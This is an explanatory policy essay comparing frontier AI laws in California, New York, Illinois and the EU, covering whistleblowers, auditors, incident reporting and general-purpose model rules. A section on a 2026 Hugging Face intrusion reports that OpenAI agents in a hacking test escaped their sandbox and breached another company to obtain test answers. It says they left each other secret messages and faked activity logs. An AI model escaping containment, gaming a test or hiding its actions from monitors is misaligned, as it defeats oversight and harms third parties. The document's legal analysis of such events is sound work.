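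The main new protection covers reports of danger where nobody has broken a law. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. SB 53 addresses this problem. Its phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" closely resembles one in the federal statute that protects civil servants who report wrongdoing, so this addition probably has an older source too.

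If a biosecurity specialist and a software engineer both report the skipped test, the law protects both. The specialist is a covered employee, and the engineer can use section 1102.5 because breaking the framework violates a state statute. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. But if the framework never promised a test, and both simply believe that the model is dangerous, these provisions protect only the specialist, because assessing the risk isn't part of the engineer's job, even though she may know just as much about the model.

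SB 53 also has a narrower list of who can receive a protected report. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. A specialist who told that office about a danger would have to argue that she was also reporting a violation of law and was therefore protected by section 1102.5. Reporting to the Attorney General would avoid this problem.

Other parts of the chapter go further than general law. Developers may not use contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Retaliation isn't among the violations that carry SB 53's $1 million penalty. The employee has to bring her own lawsuit, though a court can make the company pay her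 attorney's fees if she wins.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. That statute applies to all employees and covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. An engineer with no legal violation to report could therefore be better protected in New York than in California. Illinois included its own whistleblower protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's internal reporting rules as stronger than those in the other two states.

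### Auditors in both fields

Frontier AI laws could naturally borrow auditors as well as wording from laws on present harms. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

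SB 315 requires a different kind of audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The bill also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

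Illinois auditors assess the company's compliance, not the safety of its model. An auditor can find that the company skipped a test it had promised. If the framework only promises to "consider" outside testing, minutes of a meeting about it may be enough for the company to pass.

Bias audits and frontier AI audits both require independence, good records and a willingness to tell a paying client that it has failed. An experienced auditor of hiring bias could probably check whether a frontier developer had followed its approval procedure, but is unlikely to have the knowledge to judge whether a biology test was any good.

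### California's registry

Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors at the Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. AB 1405 uses California's uniform definition of AI, which the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote.

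The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, defines a covered AI audit as one that checks whatever internal controls or processes a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. The definition doesn't mention discrimination or catastrophic risk, and the audit need not be legally required. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that covered only independent audits required by state statute. SB 53 requires no audits, so that version would have left out a voluntary audit of a developer's framework. The final version covers such an audit because SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks.

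The definition produces different answers for other kinds of work:

- A bias audit qualifies if it examines the controls an employer uses to comply with California's discrimination law. A bare calculation of impact ratios is a borderline case, because it measures a tool's results and not the employer's controls.
- A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen probably isn't conducting a covered audit, because it is assessing the model itself. A firm that checks whether the developer held that test is conducting one.
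- An Illinois audit of a California company is hard to classify. Registrants must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that "state law" means California's. But if the company uses one framework in both states, the auditor is checking controls that SB 53 also requires. A clause protecting audits required by other statutes already in operation may settle the matter in the auditor's favor.

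The registry has one category, no examination and no minimum qualifications, so a bias auditor can register and then lawfully offer frontier audits. Applicants describe themselves in up to 500 words, list any relevant certifications, and submit their standard procedure and the basis for any claims about its accuracy.

The limits apply to each audit. The people assigned to it must together have the skills it needs, including specialized expertise, and must follow widely recognized standards where appropriate ones exist. A bias auditor could meet the skills requirement for a frontier audit by hiring virologists and security engineers. If the firm took the job without them, the agency could remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General, but only after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. The agency would first have to learn of the problem, and a client that paid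 for a lenient audit has little reason to report it.

Licensed accounting firms are treated separately and satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's existing standards. The agency passes suspected violations to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The legislature thus reused an established profession and its regulator, as New York did with financial supervision. The board has long experience of judging auditors' independence, but probably not of judging whether an audit team understood a frontier model.

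The independence rules may be harder to satisfy in frontier work than in bias auditing. An auditor can't assess work that it designed for the client, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Only a few companies train frontier models, so many of the people who understand them best have recently worked for one of those companies. The law is less strict about auditors going to work for the client. An early draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only prohibits seeking or accepting one during the audit.

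AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client but doesn't require a copy for the state. In the example, a voluntary audit in California could reveal the skipped test to the company's managers without the Attorney General finding out. An Illinois audit is more useful to an enforcer because the state agency receives the report. Even this limited registry is expensive to run. The Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

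### SB 813 and expert verifiers

The other bill, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a designation for auditors with proven expertise. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* requires the same agency to set up the designation procedure by 1 January 2028. To qualify as an "independent verification organization", an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must consider the auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. Clients may pay the auditor market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

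The bill repeats AB 1405's definition of a covered AI audit word for word, including the phrase "risks posed by an AI system or model", which could cover both discrimination and biological weapons. A bias specialist might therefore earn the designation for expertise in hiring tools and then advertise it to a frontier developer. The agency could prevent this by limiting each designation to particular risks, but the bill doesn't require it to.

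An early draft focused much more clearly on catastrophic risk. In the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813*, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and applicants would have had to explain how they would reduce risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of a company's control. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, certification would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A later draft gave a new state commission the power to designate the private bodies.

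The final law gives that job to the Government Operations Agency and drops the list of risks and the presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, and the law does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The designation could still influence the market, since a developer facing its first Illinois audit in 2028 might prefer a firm that California has already examined.

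## Incident reporting channels

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect, would have required companies to report algorithmic discrimination. California's channel opened in January 2026 and had its first public test that July, when AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation.

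### Four reporting duties

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Algorithmic discrimination by a high-risk system |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Deployers and developers |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | 90 days from discovery |
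| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Attorney General; developers also had to tell the deployers they knew of |

The three frontier laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They differ in how quickly a developer must report an incident and to whom.

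If a California developer discovers on 1 March that thieves copied the weights of its frontier model and used the model in an attack that injured a dozen people, it has until 16 March to report this to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the act's text in GovBuddy, the reporting form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may add information later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

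Under SB 53, if a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. It is unclear whether the developer must also report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The law makes the 15-day duty to report to the office "subject to" the 24-hour one, and a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the faster report as the alternative for urgent cases. On that reading, the office could miss the most serious incidents unless the authority that received the report passed it on.

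Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because the legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. The office or the Attorney General may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information. Because so few companies train frontier models, a report on one or two incidents might have to be very vague to conceal who was involved.

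SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify the people or companies their models have harmed, though its drafters could have copied such a duty from either of two earlier laws. California's data-breach law requires a hacked company to notify residents whose personal information the hackers obtained, and Colorado's AI act would have made developers warn deployers.

California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of SB 53's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that follows the accepted rule complies with SB 53's reporting requirement, even if the federal rule doesn't require it to report anything to California.

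### Where the deadlines came from

Senator Scott Wiener added incident reporting and other transparency rules to SB 53 in July 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office presented them as drawing on the recommendations of Governor Newsom's working group. But Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would already have required developers to report safety incidents, and the group's support probably helped him revive the idea.

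SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. New York's legislature used the same period in its 2025 version of the RAISE Act. That period was already standard in rules on data breaches and cybersecurity. The EU's data protection regulation gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, and New York's financial regulator adopted the same deadline for cybersecurity events in 2017. Congress chose it in 2022 for a law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that law also counts the 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

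The 72-hour deadline therefore very probably came from cybersecurity law and reached New York through SB 1047. The financial regulator's own rule also sets a 72-hour deadline, but this looks like a coincidence, because the legislature had chosen 72 hours before Hochul's amendments made that regulator the recipient of incident reports. New York kept the deadline when it adopted California's definition of an incident. Illinois combined the same definition and deadline, so New York's amended act was probably its model for this part.

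The source of SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is harder to trace. Federal rules on drug trials require companies to report serious and unexpected adverse reactions within 15 days, and fatal or life-threatening ones within seven. The EU AI Act also generally sets a 15-day limit for reporting a "serious incident" involving a high-risk system. Either may have influenced the drafters, but 15 days is a common period in law, so the match alone is weak evidence of copying.

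California's 24-hour rule came later. A July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the rule among the committee's amendments.

### Which offices receive the reports

In July 2025, SB 53 still directed incident reports to the Attorney General. By 5 September, the bill directed them to the Office of Emergency Services instead, but the Attorney General remained the enforcer. This separation may make companies more willing to report, although the office can still forward reports to the Attorney General.

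The Office of Emergency Services had worked on AI before SB 53. Newsom's 2023 executive order on generative AI involved it in analysing threats to the state's energy infrastructure. Senate Bill 896, which he signed in September 2024, asked it to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure more broadly, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. Those duties were closer to SB 53 than to laws on discrimination or deepfakes because they concerned large-scale dangers, but they didn't include receiving incident reports from AI developers.

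The office's existing cybersecurity work was probably more useful to the new channel. Cal OES publishes its notices about SB 53 on its cybersecurity center's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center already shares information about cyber threats with other agencies, so it is well placed to understand a theft of model weights, though it may have less experience judging whether a model has deceived its developer.

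None of the three states reused a reporting channel it had built for harms AI already causes. Illinois chose an emergency agency to receive reports, and New York chose a financial regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has for years required companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within 10 days, and it posts the reports online. SB 53 sets a longer deadline, sends reports to a different recipient and does not make them public. Colorado's channel had never operated, so other states could at most copy its text, and SB 53 has none of that channel's distinctive features.

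People also cannot use the new channel to report present harms. CalMatters (2025) quotes critics who object that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation and AI's potential to perpetuate racism and sexism. Someone who believes a frontier model discriminated against her would have to use another law.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, which cover access to weights, mass harm, loss of control and deception. The table compares the version the Assembly committee examined in July 2025 with the two versions in the final act, one in the reporting chapter and the other in the Labor Code's whistleblower chapter.

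| Kind of incident | July 2025 bill | Final act, for reports | Final act, Labor Code copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, change to or removal of model weights | Always counted | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures as for reports |
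| Loss of control of a model | If it caused death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as for reports |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Counted outside a test designed to elicit it | Same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as for reports |

Under the final act, only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights and use the model to steal from bank accounts, the developer does not have to report it unless someone is hurt or the losses exceed $1 billion. A fall in the developer's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

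The Labor Code's mention of property damage affects only which employees count as working on incident risk and so have whistleblower protection. An engineer who works to prevent theft of model weights that might lead to financial losses would more clearly qualify under the Labor Code's version. It would be odd to protect her for working to prevent an incident the company need not report, unless legislators wanted the protection to be broader than the reporting duty.

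The wording on mass harm also leaves unclear whether harm below the threshold must be reported. Catastrophic risk is a *risk* of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a report is due when harm results from its "materialization". Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that could have killed hundreds, but the weapon partly fails and kills ten. Arnold and Llerena treat the figures as a minimum for actual harm, so the ten deaths would not require a report. A state lawyer could reply that the risk materialized when someone used the weapon, and that its partial failure was luck. The statute supports either reading, though the first is more natural.

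The new conditions also weakened the 24-hour rule. When the committee added that rule in July, any theft of weights was a critical safety incident, so a developer that learned thieves were about to use its model in an attack would have had to warn an authority within a day. In the final act, a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give that warning before the attack. The rule still applies when a first attack has hurt people and another is coming, and it can also apply to deception.

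### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. The company had been running an internal test of how well the models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

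Three parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident clearly don't cover the intrusion. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the act counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. Access to a frontier model's weights has the same requirement, so it would not matter under the act if the agents had also reached them. The damage was also far below the act's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI therefore had a duty to report the intrusion only if it met the several conditions in the part of the definition that covers deception.

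To meet this condition, the models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena found this arguable, since the models had bypassed restrictions but the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide it. In late August the research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is clearly deceptive, and avoiding detection seems to be its only plausible purpose, so this condition now looks satisfied.

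The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive the company. Their reading fits the text better, since "this behavior" refers to the deceptive techniques. KQED's reading would also exclude much of the deception that happens during testing, when developers may be running their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

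The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 says such a risk can arise from, among other things, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, and their target was a real company, so the state could argue that similar agents might cause far greater damage next time. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this is enough. They point out that most capability improvements raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, and that this intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

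The act also doesn't specify the starting point for measuring an increase in risk. If OpenAI already believed that its models could carry out serious cyberattacks, it could say that the intrusion merely confirmed its earlier assessment. A company that had underestimated its models would find it harder to make that argument, so cautious developers have a better reason not to report than careless ones do.

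California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The condition on catastrophic risk makes Snow's conclusion defensible. But he testified before METR published its findings on the faked logs, and neither statement explains which condition the intrusion failed to meet.

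OpenAI apparently did not file a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not mention SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure rules and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI may still have filed a confidential report, since people outside the state government would not necessarily know about it.

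If the duty had applied, its deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, but Mission Local reports that the company had noticed irregular activity in May. A 15-day deadline counted from 21 July would have fallen on 5 August, while one counted from a discovery in May would have passed well before the attack on Hugging Face in July. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, and a developer could argue that early warning signs are not yet an incident.

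A report might not have told the state much anyway. OpenAI's public account already contained more than SB 53 requires, and Arnold and Llerena list many questions that a short report would leave open, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment and how long OpenAI took to notice. The state also receives no information to check whether an incident qualifies until the developer has decided that it does and given its reasons.

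### The amendments that narrowed the definition

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would very probably have required a report of the intrusion. It covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, and the intrusion imposed real costs on Hugging Face. It also covered deception without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk, so the faked logs could have been enough. That version already had the exclusion for evaluations, but even if the exclusion had ruled out deception as a ground for reporting, loss of control would have remained one.

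The gap therefore comes from amendments legislators made by 5 September 2025. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by restricting some incidents "to those that actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes Wiener's bargaining with industry in the final weeks, which also limited the problems employees were protected for reporting.

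This harm-based wording did not come from present-harm AI laws. Colorado's act tied its notices to harm, but SB 1047, New York's first RAISE Act and the July version of SB 53 all covered some dangerous events before harm occurred, and frontier drafters later dropped this broader language.

Opponents had a reasonable objection to at least one part of the July text, which counted any unauthorized access to model weights as a reportable incident. An employee who opened a file without permission could have triggered a report to the state. Legislators could have excluded trivial access while still covering theft. Removing property damage from the provision on loss of control is harder to justify, because an escaped model that damages someone's property is unlikely to be a trivial matter.

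Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, which describes the agents' behavior well. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that the intrusion met this requirement, as it could with the similar one in SB 53. SB 1047 would have improved the state's chances of getting a report, but the July 2025 text was a clearer basis for requiring one.

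New York and Illinois copied the narrowed definition, California's compromise with its opponents, before it had been tested on a prominent case. Like SB 1047, New York's first RAISE Act counted autonomous behavior as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The 2026 amendments replaced that language with California's wording. Pritzker signed Illinois's law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

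### Reporting after Hugging Face

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The first yearly incident report, due in January 2027, may therefore be nearly empty, and readers would not be able to tell from an empty report whether the year was safe or the law's definition of an incident missed the year's main events.

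States have also sought information in other ways. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, and quotes Bonta as saying the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. Neither CBS News nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

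Both legal theories are much older than AI law, and neither depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. Both remedies go well beyond SB 53's penalties. But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about an incident. Bonta could bring this one partly because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public. The Associated Press quotes his complaint that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

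OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This description closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion and doesn't depend on anyone being injured. But the proposal concerns monitoring, and developers would have to report such conduct only if the definition of a critical safety incident also changed.

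In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that expanded requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising their costs, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. His objection applies more to monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, than to reporting, since a short statement to a state office costs very little once a company knows what happened.

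Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much the government would learn about risk from an event. Companies would have to report model theft, loss of control, and unexpected behavior that revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, even if no harm resulted. Arnold and Llerena would keep the current narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and let an agency adjust the scope by regulation. A test based on what officials would learn is less predictable for companies than a list of harms, so it would depend heavily on those regulations.

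New York is closest to having the necessary powers. Its new office may be able to ask for information about events like the Hugging Face intrusion through rulemaking. In California, the legislature would have to revise the wording it narrowed in 2025, and the yearly review of SB 53's definitions doesn't cover "critical safety incident".

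## Adding general-purpose models to the EU AI Act

The EU's rules for the most capable models are a chapter of a law that the European Commission first drafted to deal with hiring software, credit scoring and unsafe products. Unlike California's drafters, who could take single parts from older statutes and ignore the rest, the EU's negotiators were adding to a bill already partway through the legislature. Wherever they wrote nothing new, the existing text applied to the models.

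### A law organized around purposes

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and modeled it on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, assesses the hazards of that use, and shows that the product meets safety requirements, often by following a technical standard. It can then attach the CE mark and sell the product. National market-surveillance authorities check goods on sale and can make a company withdraw dangerous ones.

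The proposal applied much the same steps to AI systems. A system's risk class depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider (the act's word for developer) specified in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The proposal banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, or if its purpose was on a list that included hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. The proposal imposed few or no new duties on most other AI.

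A large language model has no specific intended purpose. Suppose a company rents one out, and one customer uses it to write advertisements while another builds a tool on it that marks school exams. Because exam marking is on the list of high-risk uses, the second customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to document how it was trained and tested. That customer can't answer most of the questions because it didn't train the model. The company that did train it has no duties, since it never named exam marking as a purpose. The list also missed dangers that no provider would name as a purpose, such as helping someone make a nerve agent.

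### Three repairs

EU governments had begun to work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, although Anna Lenhart, who wrote the entry on the act for Cavello and colleagues, dates the problem to its arrival. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text already contained rules for "general purpose AI systems". Any such system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider could have avoided this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith. The Council based these rules on a system's possible uses instead of its intended purpose, but it kept the list of high-risk uses, so the rules still would not have covered dangers missing from the list,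 such as help with making nerve agents.

The European Parliament's June 2023 text dropped the link to purposes and placed duties on every provider of a "foundation model", however customers used it. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have had to summarize the copyrighted works used in training.

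The Parliament's draft defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". California's SB 53 repeats the last two phrases. The final EU act uses the more usual "distinct tasks", so SB 53 very probably took this part of its definition from the Parliament's wording, which EU negotiators had discarded.

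In the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, partly out of concern for young European AI companies, and the Council argued for self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed putting the heavier duties only on the most capable models, and the negotiators agreed on a version of this in December 2023.

The resulting chapter covers every general-purpose AI model. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk", open-source or not, must also test them (including by adversarial methods), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft.

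A model falls into the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, whereas California's higher threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model.

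In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) doubts that this difference will matter much. He argues that the compute threshold will have more influence than the word "presumption" suggests, because the act gives a small regulator no other guide to which models to look at. He also asks whether the definition of a general-purpose model covers GPT-3 or even GPT-2, two early OpenAI models.

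The Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the chapter began to apply, treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 and roughly a hundred times fewer for GPT-2, so only GPT-3 exceeds the threshold. The test is indicative, and the guidelines exclude models that only transcribe speech or compose music, even if their training exceeded the threshold. Stan Adams, in the same handbook as Lenhart, notes that the Commission did not explain the definition's requirement that a model perform its tasks "competently". The word implies that only competent models are dangerous enough to regulate, which he doubts.

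The act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Lenhart points out that discrimination and error also occur in much older systems. It is therefore unclear whether a frontier model's bias is "specific" to its capabilities. The people drafting the code of practice that accompanies the chapter argued over this question and settled on four risks that a provider must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They told providers to consider other risks as well.

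The rules for anything customers build still depend on its purpose. Lenhart repeats an example from the legal scholar Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick, in which a teacher grades pupils with a general chatbot. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the teacher or the school may have become the provider of a high-risk system. Moving the burden back to the model's developer would not be easy, because the developer cannot foresee every use and would have to tune a separate model for each one it did foresee.

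### A reporting rule from product safety

The 2021 proposal included a rule on reporting a "serious incident", for high-risk systems only, that resembles a rule on medical devices. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The three matching deadlines are strong evidence that the AI Act's were copied from the medical device regulation.

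The final act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. When the negotiators added the chapter on models, they reused the term but not the reporting deadlines. Article 55 only requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

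In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) describe Article 55's lack of a fixed reporting period as a weakness. They treat a reporting duty as a chain with a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Without a fixed period, there is no particular day on which a provider's report becomes late.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, which the table compares with those of Article 73. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it.

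| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Models with systemic risk, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
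| Near miss | Not listed | No incident report; may require an update to the provider's safety documents |

The code keeps the inherited reporting schedule and adds a row for breaches, which the schedule had left out. A model that copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody causes none of the four harms on the act's list, but under the code a signatory should still report it within five days. A reluctant provider could argue that the breach must also lead to one of those harms, because the code can't widen a definition in the act. Even so, the code comes much closer than SB 53 to covering events like the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the code, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days.

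The code's rules on near misses are weaker. Schwab and colleagues explain that it defines near misses, but providers need to act only if they have reasonable grounds to think that one has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these rules, would then learn of the event through a revised safety framework or model report, so whether it hears of a near miss depends on the provider's judgment.

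The inherited list has one advantage over a definition written only for catastrophes because it includes fundamental rights. If a frontier model screens out applicants by race, that can be a serious incident that its developer would have to report, whereas SB 53 does not provide for such reports.

### "On the market" and "model"

The AI Act inherited its starting point from product-safety law, which applies when a company puts a product on the market. The Act's current scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but only "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Putting into service includes a company's own use, so a developer that trained a general-purpose model purely for its own research and never offered it to anyone could argue that the Act's chapter on these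 models does not apply. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a developer that later sells the model has to manage its risks throughout. The gap remains for models kept in-house indefinitely. SB 53 avoids it because its coverage does not depend on having customers.

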